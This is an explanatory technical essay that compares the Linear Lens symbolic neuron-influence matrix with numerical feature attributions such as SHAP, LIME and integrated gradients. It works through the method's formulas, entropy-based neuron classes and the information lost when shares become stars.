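# Human-readable symbols for neural activations compared with numerical feature attribution

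## What do a symbolic display and a numerical attribution each show?

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output by dividing it among the inputs. The result is usually a list of numbers. For a forecast of electricity use, the list might show how many kilowatt-hours are due to the temperature and how many to the hour of the day. A symbolic display replaces the numbers with a few ordered marks. The Qualitative Symbolic Matrix, for example, is a table with a row for each neuron of a network, a column for each input and one of four marks (★★★, ★★, ★ or ◦) in every cell. *Linear Lens* (Danish, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) proposed it as part of an explanation method also called Linear Lens.

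Whether people understand a model better from symbols than from numbers is only partly a question of notation, because the symbolic matrix and a typical numerical attribution also describe different parts of the network.

### Inside the network

Danish and colleagues trained networks to forecast a building's electricity use for the next 24 hours from records of the past 24. Their data came from ten buildings, including a student residence they call Residence 1. The input variables, called features, are temperature, hour of the day, energy use, day of the year, day of the week and day of the month. (The description of the forecasting set-up counts only five features, but the matrix has six columns.) Before training, the researchers rescaled the features to a common range so that those with large values would not dominate the others.

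A neuron is the smallest working part. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant of its own, the bias. Training the network means adjusting the weights and biases until the forecasts are good. The sum is the neuron's pre-activation:

$$p = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$$

The neuron then applies a fixed nonlinear function to $p$ to get its activation. ReLU, a common choice, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, a neuron might have weights of 1.5 for temperature, 0.1 for hour and −0.7 for energy use, zero weights elsewhere, and a bias of −0.3. At a warm midday hour, with scaled inputs of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6, the three products are 1.20, 0.05 and −0.42. Adding them and the bias gives a pre-activation of 0.53, which ReLU leaves unchanged. If the temperature input were 0.2 instead, the pre-activation would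 be −0.37 and the activation would be 0.

A layer is a group of neurons that receive the same inputs. The smallest network for Residence 1 had 64 neurons in its first layer. Their activations were the inputs to a second layer of 24 neurons, a number chosen to match the 24 hours of the forecast.

Linear Lens measures at the pre-activation. Up to that point every product is visible, so a reader can see that temperature contributed 1.20 in the example above. After the nonlinear function, only a single number remains. From the second layer onward, the inputs are other neurons' activations, and the original features appear only indirectly.

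### One forecast beside one neuron

Much numerical attribution uses one of three methods. SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*) gives each feature a signed number for its effect on one prediction, averaged over the orders in which the features could be added. These numbers sum to the difference between that prediction and the model's average prediction. LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*) runs the model on altered copies of one input and fits a simple model, usually a short linear formula, to the outputs, giving the closest copies the most weight. Integrated gradients (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*) adds up the output's sensitivity to each feature along a straight line from a neutral baseline input to the actual input.

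The table compares a SHAP-style attribution with one row of a symbolic matrix. The attribution's numbers are invented, but the symbols are a real row for a first-layer neuron in a Residence 1 network, taken from the matrix that Danish and colleagues published.

| | Temperature | Hour | Energy use | Day of year | Day of week | Day of month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to one forecast (kWh, invented) | +22 | +15 | +9 | −6 | −7 | +2 |
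| Influence on one neuron | ★★ | ◦ | ★ | ◦ | ★ | ◦ |

Suppose the model's average forecast is 240 kWh and its forecast for 3 p.m. tomorrow is 275 kWh. The six numbers add up to the difference of 35 kWh. Each has a unit and a direction, and all six apply to a single hour, so the full forecast would need 24 such rows. The numbers are already somewhat compressed, because the network has 144 inputs (24 past values for each of six features) and each number in the invented row is the sum of one feature's 24 contributions.

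In the row of marks, ★★ stands for strong influence, ★ for moderate and ◦ for weak. The marks have no unit, sign or total. They are based on the average size of input times weight over many samples, so they do not describe any particular day.

The two rows are consistent even though hour of the day has +15 in one and ◦ in the other. This neuron makes little use of the hour, but the forecast depends on all the neurons in the layer, and others may use the hour heavily. Conversely, temperature could have two stars for this neuron but little effect on the forecast through this neuron, if later layers gave its activation a weight near zero.

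### Measure and format

The two rows differ in what they measure and in how they present it, and each choice can be made independently of the other. Danish and colleagues present influence on a neuron as numbers. For neuron 5 in a two-layer Residence 1 network, temperature has a share of 0.60, day of the year 0.15, hour and day of the week 0.10 each, and energy use 0.05. They also present influence on a forecast as stars, in a trace of the first forecast hour for Residence 1 where temperature has ★★★ and energy use ★★. SHAP values can take different forms too. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025), which treats the delivery of an explanation as a separate design problem, lists bar charts, tables and verbal summaries as ways to present the same values. One could also round them to stars, with an extra mark for the sign.

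An experiment that gives one group a star matrix and another a SHAP chart changes both the measure and the format. If the star group did better, the experimenter could not tell whether the stars or the information about neurons made the difference. To test the notation alone, the experimenter has to hold the measure fixed, either by comparing stars with the influence shares they represent or by comparing SHAP values written as numbers with SHAP values shown as symbols.

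Even a study meant to vary only the format of an explanation can vary the model too. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked participants to predict whether university students would drop out, then showed them an AI suggestion and let them revise their prediction. The explanation always gave feature importances, as coloured highlighting, a bar chart or text. Compared with people who saw no explanation, participants took about 1.9 times as long over the revised decision with highlighting, 3.2 times with the bar chart and 4.0 times with text. But the highlighting group saw scripted suggestions from a mock AI, while the bar-chart and text groups worked with a trained linear model and its SHAP values. Only the bar chart and the text share a model, and the confidence intervals of those two estimates overlap widely.

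In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by a language model raised self-rated understanding for seven kinds of attribution display, from LIME bar charts to SHAP plots, by 0.19 to 0.53 on the study's scale. The paper does not rank the displays by these gains, because separating the effect of the method from that of the task would have required testing several methods on the same scenario.

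### Terms for judging a display

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a full description of the model, and they settle for local fidelity, a match with the model's behaviour near the input being explained. A row of marks may be perfectly faithful to one neuron's weights without showing how the model produced its forecast.

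Comprehension is how well a person can answer questions about the model after seeing an explanation. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) tested it with three multiple-choice questions about a loan model, which asked whether the model would approve an applicant, which feature had the most predictive power, and which factors pushed the decision towards yes or no. A reader with only the row of marks above could name the strongest feature for one neuron but would otherwise have to guess the answers.

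Self-rated comprehension is a different quantity. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) defines perceived understandability as users' own evaluation of how well they grasp an explanation and what it adds to their picture of the system. The Linear Lens questionnaire uses self-ratings of this kind, in which people agree or disagree with statements such as "The explanation was clear and easy to follow." Spillner and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier work about such ratings, that people tend to overestimate how well they understand a process or device.

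Trust is a person's stated confidence in something, such as a prediction, a model, or an explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a single prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. Participants rated their trust in the explanation on the Linear Lens questionnaire, which had no item about either of these kinds of trust.

Reliance is what people do rather than what they report. Spillner and colleagues recorded each participant's first choice, showed the AI's suggestion, and counted how often people switched when the two disagreed. Kaufman and colleagues note that willingness to accept a model's output, the most common measure of trust, often does not reflect how much people trust the model, since someone may follow a recommendation and still distrust the system behind it. More trust or reliance is good only when the model performs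 well enough to justify it, and a display that made people confident in a bad forecaster would do harm.

The last term is cognitive load, the mental effort an explanation requires. Danish and colleagues divide it into three parts. Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the subject, extraneous load comes from how the explanation presents it (an unlabelled graph, for instance), and germane load is the useful effort of working out, for example, that a neuron tracks temperature. Changing the format should mainly affect extraneous load, but changing the measure may also affect intrinsic load, because how a single neuron works is a different subject from why a model made a forecast, and probably a harder one for most people who run buildings.

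### What Linear Lens set out to fix

Danish and colleagues, four researchers at Western University in Canada, published their method online in April 2026 in *Machine Learning with Applications*. They blame users' lack of trust in existing explanations on how those explanations present reasoning and on their use of intervention, which means changing something and watching the effect. The first complaint is mostly about format, and the second is mostly about measurement.

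One argument made for the symbolic matrix is that numeric weights and activations are often too dense or ambiguous to interpret. Counting one value per neuron and feature, a first layer of 64 neurons and six features has 384 influence values, and the widest layers tested, with 512 neurons, have 3,072. Ribeiro and colleagues similarly wrote in 2016 that nobody could be expected to follow a prediction to which hundreds or thousands of features contribute, even if they could inspect every weight. They proposed capping the number of features in an explanation. The symbolic matrix instead keeps every cell but shows each value less precisely, so a full matrix for the widest layer would still hold 3,072 marks. The published matrix has 32 rows, drawn from ten buildings and three types of network. The argument against numeric displays applies much more to raw weights than to a SHAP chart with six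 bars.

They object to intervention because it gives users an explanation of a modified model instead of the original one they wanted explained. They count three practices as intervention: perturbing the inputs, editing the weights, and activation patching, in which a researcher overwrites a neuron's activation during a run and observes what changes downstream. The objection is true for edited weights and patched activations, but too strong for SHAP and LIME, which vary the inputs and leave the network unchanged. Sundararajan and colleagues likewise state that integrated gradients needs "no modification to the original network".

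A weaker form of the objection holds. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves suspect that Shapley-style methods, which mix values from the actual input with values from a baseline, can produce combinations unlike anything in the training data, and that these may lead to odd attributions. For the residence, such a combination could be a January temperature on a July date. The unaltered network does compute an output for such an hour, but the building has never had that weather.

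Linear Lens avoids this by using only recorded inputs and the trained weights, and it addresses the complaint about density by using stars and circles. It therefore differs from SHAP in both what it measures and how it displays the result. The 400 people who rated its explanations had no SHAP or LIME display to compare them with, so their ratings cannot show whether the symbols are better than numbers.

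## How are activations turned into stars and circles?

Linear Lens derives its stars and circles from the products of inputs and weights, and uses activations only as the inputs to later layers. In every layer, it averages the size of each product over many samples and converts the averages into shares, which the stars and circles represent. It then measures how evenly each neuron's shares are spread over the inputs and uses that measure to assign the neuron to one of three classes.

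### From products to shares

For neuron $i$ and feature $j$, the influence score is the average absolute value of input times weight over $m$ samples:

$$\mu_{j,i} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \left| x_{k,j}\, W_{i,j} \right|$$

Here $x_{k,j}$ is the value of feature $j$ in sample $k$, and $W_{i,j}$ is the neuron's weight for that feature. The score doesn't include the bias. The neuron from the earlier example has weights of 1.5 for temperature, 0.1 for hour and −0.7 for energy use. With only two samples, the scaled inputs might be 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6 in a warm hour and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 in a cool one. The temperature products are then 1.20 and 0.30, so temperature's score is 0.75. The hour product is 0.05 in both samples, so hour's score is 0.05. The energy product is −0.42 in both, and the absolute value makes its score 0.42.

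Because a weight is the same for every sample, it can come out of the average:

$$\mu_{j,i} = |W_{i,j}| \times \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} |x_{k,j}|$$

The recorded data affect the score only through each feature's average size. Two neurons in the same first layer share those averages, so any difference between their scores comes from their weights.

The next step divides each score by the neuron's total, which gives the influence share:

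$$\pi_{i,j} = \frac{\mu_{j,i}}{\sum_{j'=1}^{d} \mu_{j',i}}$$

In the two-sample example, the total is 1.22, and the shares are about 0.61 for temperature, 0.04 for hour and 0.34 for energy use. Doubling all the weights would leave the shares unchanged, since the total would double too.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a family of methods that use a similar fraction to pass a network's output backwards through the layers to its inputs. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) defines an input's contribution to a neuron in the simplest version, LRP-0, as the input's product divided by the sum of all the products, times the neuron's activation. In the warm hour above, the products add up to 0.83, and a bias of −0.3 brings the activation to 0.53. LRP-0 gives contributions of 0.77 for temperature, 0.03 for hour and −0.27 for energy use, which add up to the activation. Unlike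 the influence share, LRP-0 keeps the sign and describes a single sample rather than an average over samples.

LRP-0 and Linear Lens also differ for the cool hour. The neuron's activation is 0, and so is every LRP-0 contribution, but Linear Lens still counts that hour's products.

Danish and colleagues defend measuring contributions before the activation function because functions such as ReLU and sigmoid are monotonic, so they never reverse the order of two numbers. They reason that a feature that contributes more before the function will still contribute more after it. But a neuron applies its function to the sum of the products, not to each product. Monotonicity ensures that a larger sum never gives a smaller activation, and doesn't determine how to divide the activation among the features. Danish and colleagues also note that ReLU can flatten negative values. It would be safer to read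 a share as describing a neuron's input than its output.

### Entropy and the three classes

Danish and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a made-up neuron. Its five features have influence scores of 2.1, 1.8, 0.4, 0.5 and 1.5, which add up to 6.3.

| Feature | Influence score $\mu$ | Share $\pi$ | $-\pi \ln \pi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.333 | 0.366 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.286 | 0.358 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.063 | 0.175 |
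| 4 | 0.5 | 0.079 | 0.201 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.238 | 0.342 |
| Total | 6.3 | 1 | 1.442 |

The last column adds up to the neuron's entropy:

$$e_i = -\sum_{j=1}^{d} \pi_{i,j} \ln \pi_{i,j}$$

Entropy is 0 when one feature has the whole share, and it is highest, at $\ln d$, when all $d$ features have equal shares. For five features the maximum is $\ln 5 = 1.61$, and this neuron's entropy of 1.44 is about 90% of that. Three features account for most of its input, but its entropy is still much closer to the maximum than to 0.

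A second made-up neuron has values of 0.90, 0.10, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.10. Danish and colleagues read it as dominated by the first feature, which makes up half of the total. Its entropy is 1.30, a little below the 1.44 of the neuron with three strong features.

The raw entropy does not settle the class. Linear Lens compares it with the entropies of the other neurons in the layer, using the z-score

$$z_i = \frac{e_i - \mu_e}{\sigma_e}$$

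where $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ are the mean and standard deviation of entropy across the layer. A neuron with $z$ below −1.645 is monosemantic, one with $z$ above 1.645 is dead, and everything between is polysemantic. The cut-offs come from the standard normal distribution, which has 5% of its values beyond 1.645 on each side. If a layer's entropies followed that distribution, the rule would make about 90% of the neurons polysemantic whatever the network had learned.

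The five-feature neuron is not part of a layer, so its z-score can't be calculated. With an invented layer mean of 1.40 and standard deviation of 0.12, its z-score would be 0.35, which would make it polysemantic. Danish and colleagues also classify it as polysemantic, but informally, because no single share exceeds 0.8 and several are substantial.

The made-up neuron could be classified differently in a real layer. One neuron in the query part of the transformer for the office building has shares of 0.05, 0.35, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20. Its entropy is 1.48, and Danish and colleagues list it as monosemantic, with a z-score below −1.645. The made-up neuron's entropy is even lower, so it would also be monosemantic in that layer, even though its largest share is a third.

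A small difference in entropy can also separate polysemantic neurons from dead ones. In a three-layer network for Residence 2, neuron 12 has shares between 0.16 and 0.28 and an entropy of about 1.59, so it counts as polysemantic. Neuron 8 has shares between 0.18 and 0.22 and an entropy of about 1.61, so it counts as dead. In some layers, no neuron could count as dead. For example, if a layer's mean entropy were 1.50 and the standard deviation 0.10, a dead neuron would need an entropy above 1.66, which is higher than the maximum for five features.

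Danish and colleagues state that the thresholds are relative to the layer, not universal. Readers may still take the class names to mean more than that, because interpretability researchers use the same words in a different sense. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) call a neuron monosemantic when it corresponds to a single semantic concept. That concept need not be an input column. A neuron active only during summer heatwaves on weekday afternoons would arguably represent one concept, but Linear Lens would probably class it as polysemantic because it would draw on temperature, day of the year, day of the week and hour.

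Linear Lens departs further from the usual meaning of "dead", which describes a neuron that never activates. It calls a neuron dead when no feature has a clearly larger share than the others. Such a neuron may still have large weights and a large activation, because the shares do not depend on the overall size of the weights. Conversely, a neuron with nearly all its share on temperature and a very negative bias might never activate, but Linear Lens would still class it as monosemantic.

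### The regression for polysemantic neurons

For a polysemantic neuron, Linear Lens adds a regression to test whether its leading features account for its behaviour. The analyst picks the features whose shares exceed a threshold, for which Danish and colleagues suggest 0.15 as an example, and fits a linear formula that predicts the neuron's pre-activation from those features alone:

$$\hat{p}_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j \in S_i} \beta_j x_j$$

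$S_i$ is the set of selected features, and the $\beta$s are coefficients the regression estimates. In the made-up neuron, features 1, 2 and 5 pass the threshold, with shares of 0.33, 0.29 and 0.24, and features 3 and 4 do not. The measure of fit is $R^2$, the fraction of the variation in the pre-activation that the formula reproduces.

We can roughly estimate $R^2$ for this neuron if we assume that the five inputs are independent and have the same distribution. The weights are then proportional in size to the scores, and each feature accounts for variation in proportion to its score squared. Features 1, 2 and 5 contribute 4.41 + 3.24 + 2.25 = 9.90 out of a total of 10.31, so $R^2$ would be about 0.96. Danish and colleagues take a high value like this as confirmation that the selected features drive the neuron. A low value would point to features outside the set or, they suggest, to nonlinear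 interactions. In the first layer, it could only point to features outside the set, because the pre-activation is a weighted sum of the inputs. Danish and colleagues report no $R^2$ values for the energy networks.

### From shares to marks

Formally, the symbolic matrix is simply the table of shares, with $M_{ij} = \pi_{i,j}$ for neuron $i$ and feature $j$. To make it readable, Danish and colleagues replace each number with one of the four marks. They give no numerical cut-offs for the matrix. The nearest thing to a scale comes later in the paper, in the legend for tracing influence through several layers:

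| Mark | Meaning in the legend | Approximate influence |
|---|---|---|
| ★★★ | very strong | 60% |
| ★★ | strong | 30% |
| ★ | moderate | 10% |
| ◦ | negligible | none given |

These are typical values rather than boundaries, so a share of 0.45 could fall on either side. Readers also can't work out the boundaries by matching the published shares to the published marks. The example neurons with numerical shares have five features, whose shares already add up to 1, but the matrix has a sixth column for day of the month. The neurons' numbering doesn't link the two tables either.

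Any worked conversion therefore has to assume cut-offs. The next table uses two sets, neither of which comes from Danish and colleagues. The first puts the boundaries halfway between the legend's figures, so ★★★ starts at 0.45, ★★ at 0.20 and ★ at 0.05. The second treats the legend's figures as minimums, so ★★★ starts at 0.60, ★★ at 0.30 and ★ at 0.10. The rows show the made-up neuron and three neurons from the energy networks.

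| Neuron | Shares | Halfway cut-offs | Legend figures as minimums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up neuron | 0.33, 0.29, 0.06, 0.08, 0.24 | ★★, ★★, ★, ★, ★★ | ★★, ★, ◦, ◦, ★ |
| House 1, neuron 17 (monosemantic) | 0.92, 0.03, 0.02, 0.02, 0.01 | ★★★, ◦, ◦, ◦, ◦ | ★★★, ◦, ◦, ◦, ◦ |
| Residence 1, neuron 5 (monosemantic) | 0.60, 0.10, 0.05, 0.15, 0.10 | ★★★, ★, ★, ★, ★ | ★★★, ★, ◦, ★, ★ |
| Residence 2, neuron 8 (dead) | 0.22, 0.20, 0.18, 0.20, 0.20 | ★★, ★★, ★, ★★, ★★ | ★, ★, ★, ★, ★ |

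House 1's neuron gets the same row either way. The made-up neuron goes from five starred features to three, and the two features with shares of 0.33 and 0.29 no longer get the same marks.

The dead neuron gets stars in every column under both sets, but Danish and colleagues draw dead neurons as rows of circles. Five shares that add up to 1 cannot all be below 0.20, so either the researchers set quite a high boundary for a circle or they do not base the marks for dead neurons on the shares alone.

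### Deeper layers

For a neuron in the second layer, Linear Lens uses the same formulas but replaces the features with the first layer's activations. The score is the average of $|a_{k,u} W_{i,u}|$, where $a_{k,u}$ is the activation of upstream neuron $u$ for sample $k$. The shares, entropy and z-score follow as before. With 64 upstream neurons, the maximum entropy rises to $\ln 64 = 4.16$.

The shares now show which neurons feed a neuron, and a reader who wants to know about temperature has to look up what those neurons respond to. Danish and colleagues give the deeper neurons new names for this reason:

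- A *unimodal* neuron gets most of its input from one upstream neuron that has itself been traced to a single feature. Their example is a second-layer neuron that draws 85% of its activation from a first-layer temperature neuron.
- A *multimodal* neuron gets substantial input from several upstream neurons, whatever their class.
- A *muted* neuron has no upstream neuron that contributes meaningfully, or has very diffuse input.
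- A *compositional* neuron is in the final layer and combines several streams of influence into the forecast.

A neuron's role depends on both its input shares and the roles of the upstream neurons, so the z-score alone cannot determine it. Suppose a second-layer neuron takes 85% of its input from one polysemantic neuron that mixes temperature, hour and energy use. Its entropy would be low, but its input would not trace back to a single feature. The definitions do not cover this case, though the discussion of the results suggests that the neuron would count as multimodal. The opposite problem arises when a neuron is fed by two upstream neurons that both respond only to temperature. Read literally, the definition makes this neuron multimodal because it has several sources, even though they all trace back to a single feature.

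In the third layer, the same procedure uses the second layer's activations as inputs. A neuron that takes its input mostly from a unimodal temperature neuron is also a unimodal temperature neuron. If it takes input from both that neuron and a multimodal one, it is multimodal.

### From temperature to the forecast

Danish and colleagues use these roles to trace the forecast value for the first of the 24 hours at Residence 1 through a three-layer fully connected network with 64 units. Four of the twelve rows in their trace follow.

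| Feature | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Influence on first hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | $n_1$ (monosemantic) | $n_{13}$ (unimodal) | $n_{23}$ (unimodal) | ★★★ |
| Energy use + hour + day of week | $n_8$ (polysemantic) | $n_{20}$ (multimodal) | $n_{30}$ (multimodal) | ★★ |
| Hour + day of month | $n_{10}$ (polysemantic) | $n_{22}$ (multimodal) | $n_{32}$ (multimodal) | ★ |
| Unused feature | $n_{12}$ (dead) | $n_{22}$ (muted) | $n_{31}$ (muted) | ◦ |

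The temperature row begins at $n_1$, whose input is mostly temperature times its weight. The activation of $n_1$ is the main input to $n_{13}$, whose activation is the main input to $n_{23}$. Because one source dominates at each step, all three neurons keep the label "temperature". The forecast for the first hour uses $n_{23}$, and the path gets three stars.

A neuron can respond only to temperature and still have little effect on the forecast, so the star rating needs the strength of the last connection and some rule for combining the steps, as well as the roles. Danish and colleagues say the paths are "computed systematically rather than selected illustratively", but they give no formula for a path's total strength.

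One natural rule would multiply the shares along the path. Suppose, with invented numbers, that temperature makes up 0.92 of the input to $n_1$, $n_1$ makes up 0.85 of the input to $n_{13}$, $n_{13}$ makes up 0.80 of the input to $n_{23}$, and $n_{23}$ makes up 0.30 of the input to the forecast. The product is 0.19, nearer to one star than three. Temperature's full influence under this rule would be the sum of the products for every path that starts at temperature. A network with layers of 64, 64 and 24 neurons, the sizes of the narrowest three-layer networks in the study, has 98,304 such paths to an output connected to the whole last layer. The trace shows only one path for each feature or combination of features, without saying why that path was chosen.

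The legend's percentages must either be very rough or measure something other than shares of the forecast. Shares should add up to roughly 100%, but the twelve rows add up to 280% if three stars count as 60%, two as 30% and one as 10%.

The table also gives some neurons conflicting roles. The second-layer neuron $n_{22}$ is multimodal in the row for hour and day of month but muted in the row for the unused feature. The third-layer neurons $n_{24}$ and $n_{31}$ each have two roles as well. If numbering restarted in each layer, the same number could appear in two columns, but that would not explain why one neuron has two roles in the same column. The table is probably best treated as a sketch of how a trace would look, not as a record that could be checked against the network.

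It is also unclear which samples the trace is based on. Danish and colleagues present the trace as an explanation of an individual forecast, but the influence score is an average over many samples. Setting $m = 1$ in the formula would make the score specific to one forecast, though they do not say whether they did so.

### Gates, queries and the 24 hours

The procedure fits a fully connected network most directly. Danish and colleagues also apply it to selected parts of two other kinds of network, without claiming that those parts are strictly comparable with ordinary neurons.

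One is the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes the 24 hours in order and carries a memory from each hour to the next. Its gates are groups of units that control this memory with outputs between 0 and 1. The input gate sets how much new information enters, and the forget gate sets how much old memory stays. Linear Lens analyzes one of these two gates. For example, a unit in House 4's forget gate has a share of 0.71 for day of the year. That unit controls how much memory the network keeps, so it affects the forecast only indirectly.

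A standard gate's pre-activation has two sources:

$$p_t = W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b$$

$x_t$ holds the features for the current hour, and $h_{t-1}$ is the LSTM's output from the previous hour, which is multiplied by the weights $U$. The Linear Lens formulas cover $W x_t$, but Danish and colleagues do not mention $U h_{t-1}$. If they left it out, the shares describe only the current hour's contribution to the gate's input, and that contribution could be small.

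The other network is a transformer, in which each hour's representation can draw on those of other hours. It multiplies each hour's vector by a matrix to produce a query, then compares the query with key vectors to set how much weight each hour gets. Linear Lens reads the query part. Time-series transformers commonly pass the raw features through a linear layer first, so the query weights apply to that layer's outputs rather than directly to temperature or hour. One could multiply the two weight matrices to recover a single weight for each feature. Danish and colleagues describe the part they read as interacting directly with the raw features, but they don't specify how the layers are connected.

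Even in the fully connected network, a neuron that receives six features for each of the past 24 hours has 144 weights, but the published formula has only one weight per feature. Danish and colleagues do not say how they reduce the 144 weights to six shares.

Taking absolute values before or after adding can change which symbol a neuron gets. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 0.6 for the latest hour's energy use and −0.6 for the hour before, so that it measures the change between them. If scaled energy use is 0.5 in both hours, the products of weight and input are 0.3 and −0.3. Taking absolute values before adding gives energy use an influence of 0.6, while adding first gives 0. The same neuron could get three stars for energy use under the first rule and a circle under the second.

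## What is lost when the numbers become symbols?

Linear Lens turns a neuron's products of input and weight into a row of marks by taking absolute values, averaging, dividing by the row total and sorting into categories. Each of these four steps discards information that a reader can't recover from the finished row. The first three losses would remain if the symbolic matrix printed every share as a decimal, so only the fourth is due to the stars and circles.

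### Sign

Suppose a neuron's product for temperature is +2, its product for energy use is −2, and the other features contribute nothing. The two products cancel, so the pre-activation equals the bias. Shares are based on absolute values, so each feature has a share of 0.50 and both get stars. A neuron with +2 for both features gets the same row, although its pre-activation is 4 plus the bias.

The row therefore doesn't show whether a neuron responds to heat or to cold, which someone who knows the building would probably want to check. The sign would be easy to keep in the first layer. Danish and colleagues used min–max scaling, which sets each feature's lowest value to 0 and its highest to 1. Because no input is negative, every product has the same sign as its weight in every sample, so one plus or minus sign per weight would be enough. A feature with 24 hourly weights could still have mixed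 signs.

Even a correct sign would describe only the effect on the neuron. If the next layer gives the neuron a negative weight, warm weather that raises the neuron's activation will lower the forecast along that path.

### Differences between cases

Suppose temperature's product is 0.9 in summer and 0.1 in winter, while the product for hour of the day is 0.5 all year. Both products average 0.5, so each feature gets a share of 0.50. Calculated separately for each season, temperature's share would be 0.64 in summer and 0.17 in winter, so the averaged shares are wrong for both seasons.

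Averaging also hides whether a feature varies. Suppose one feature is always 0.8, with a weight of 1, and another alternates between 0 and 1, with a weight of 0.8. Their average products are 0.8 and 0.4, which gives shares of 0.67 and 0.33. But every change in the pre-activation comes from the second feature, because the first always adds 0.8, as a bias would. The regression that Linear Lens runs on polysemantic neurons would not reveal this, because both features pass the suggested threshold of 0.15 and together they reproduce the pre-activation perfectly.

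### Magnitude

A neuron with an influence score of 5 for each of five features and a neuron with a score of 0.01 for each both have five shares of 0.20. Their rows and entropies are identical, although the first neuron responds strongly to all five features and the second barely responds to any.

This could matter when deciding which neurons to prune, or remove, from a network. Danish and colleagues describe neuron 8 in the three-layer Residence 2 network as inactive and suggest it might be a candidate for pruning, though they advise caution. Its nearly equal shares don't support calling it inactive, because its activation could still be the largest in the layer.

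Dividing a neuron's scores by their total can reasonably be defended, because the size of the scores means little by itself. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 doesn't change any forecast. A column of row totals would therefore help only if the outgoing weights were shown with it.

### Cut-offs

The matrix has no published cut-offs, so this example again uses the figures from the legend for forecast pathways as minimums: one star starts at 0.10, two at 0.30 and three at 0.60. A share of 0.29 then gets ★, while 0.31 and 0.59 both get ★★, so the reader can see a difference of 0.02 but not one of 0.28. Three stars cover an even wider range, from the 0.60 for temperature in Residence 1's neuron 5 to the 0.92 in House 1's neuron 17. The first neuron gets 40% of its input from other features and the second only 8%.

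Six shares that add up to 1 can be written to two decimals in about 97 million ways, but these cut-offs reduce them to only 890 different rows of marks. Most of the lost distinctions are trivial, such as the one between 0.41 and 0.42. The marks are more misleading when two nearly equal shares fall on opposite sides of a cut-off, because they then exaggerate a tiny difference.

### The published matrix against its legend

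Danish and colleagues give two legends. The legend for the layer matrix uses only the words weak, moderate, strong and very strong. The legend for pathways to a forecast includes the figures 10%, 30% and 60%, and its circle means "negligible" instead of "weak". The pathways in their small made-up example add up to 100%, but the trace for Residence 1 adds up to 280% and the trace for Residence 2 to 310%.

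Applied to the layer matrix, the pathway figures fit better than one might expect. As minimums, they allow 29 of the 32 published rows. The other three are impossible:

| Row | Network | Marks (temperature, hour, energy use, day of year, day of week, day of month) | Total of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $n_{14}$ | Transformer, House 2 | ◦, ◦, ◦, ◦, ◦, ◦ | under 60% |
| $n_{15}$ | Transformer, House 3 | ★★★, ◦, ★★, ★, ◦, ★★ | at least 130% |
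| $n_{23}$ | LSTM, House 1 | ★★, ★★, ◦, ★★★, ◦, ◦ | at least 120% |

A row of six circles cannot mean six negligible shares, whatever the cut-offs, because six shares that add up to 1 must include at least one of 0.167 or more. Danish and colleagues make a similar mistake in their text when they illustrate a dead neuron with shares all below 0.1. These could add up to 1 only if the neuron had at least 11 features.

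All 32 rows of the matrix would be possible with different cut-offs, such as one star starting at 0.17, two at 0.20 and three at 0.30. But any fixed set that works must be about this uneven. The row of circles requires one star to start above 0.167. Row $n_4$, with two ★★ features and three ★ features, requires two stars to start below 0.25, and row $n_7$ requires three stars to start below 0.50. A "weak" circle could then stand for a share of 0.16, and a "very strong" feature could supply less than half of the neuron's input.

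The marks may instead stand for influence scores, which don't have to sum to a fixed total. A row of circles would then represent a neuron whose products are all small, which fits Danish and colleagues' description of dead neurons as having uniformly low influence. But this reading would contradict their formula, which defines each cell of the matrix as a share.

Row $n_{14}$ has a further problem, because it comes from a transformer for House 2, and Danish and colleagues report no dead neurons among the 512 they counted in House 2's transformer. The row may come from one of the narrower transformers they also trained, since they don't give the width of the one in the matrix.

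Anyone who wants to reproduce the matrix would have to ask the researchers for their cut-offs and their data, which are confidential. For the four commercial and industrial buildings, Danish and colleagues cite a published collection of meter readings, the Building Data Genome Project 2, so others could perhaps train new networks on similar data. They would still have to choose their own cut-offs, and two groups could draw different matrices from identical weights. Comparing models, which Danish and colleagues list as an advantage of the matrix, is sound only if every matrix uses the same cut-offs.

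### The statistical cost of categories

Medical statisticians have studied this problem for decades, because clinical researchers often turn a measurement such as blood pressure into "high" and "low". Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei (2006), in *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression*, argue against the practice. Splitting a normally distributed variable at its median leaves 65% of the statistical efficiency of an analysis that keeps the original values, about the same as throwing away a third of the data. For an exponentially distributed variable, which has many small values and a few large ones, it leaves 48%. They also object that two people just either side of a boundary appear very different when they are very similar, as would shares of 0.29 and 0.31 with a boundary between them.

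Labels such as "high" and "low" are hard to compare when studies use different cut-offs. Studies of breast cancer, for example, had divided patients by S-phase fraction, the percentage of tumour cells that are copying their DNA, at 19 different points. Ten of the studies used the median, which ranged from 2.6% to 12.5%, so a value labelled "high" in one study could be "low" in another.

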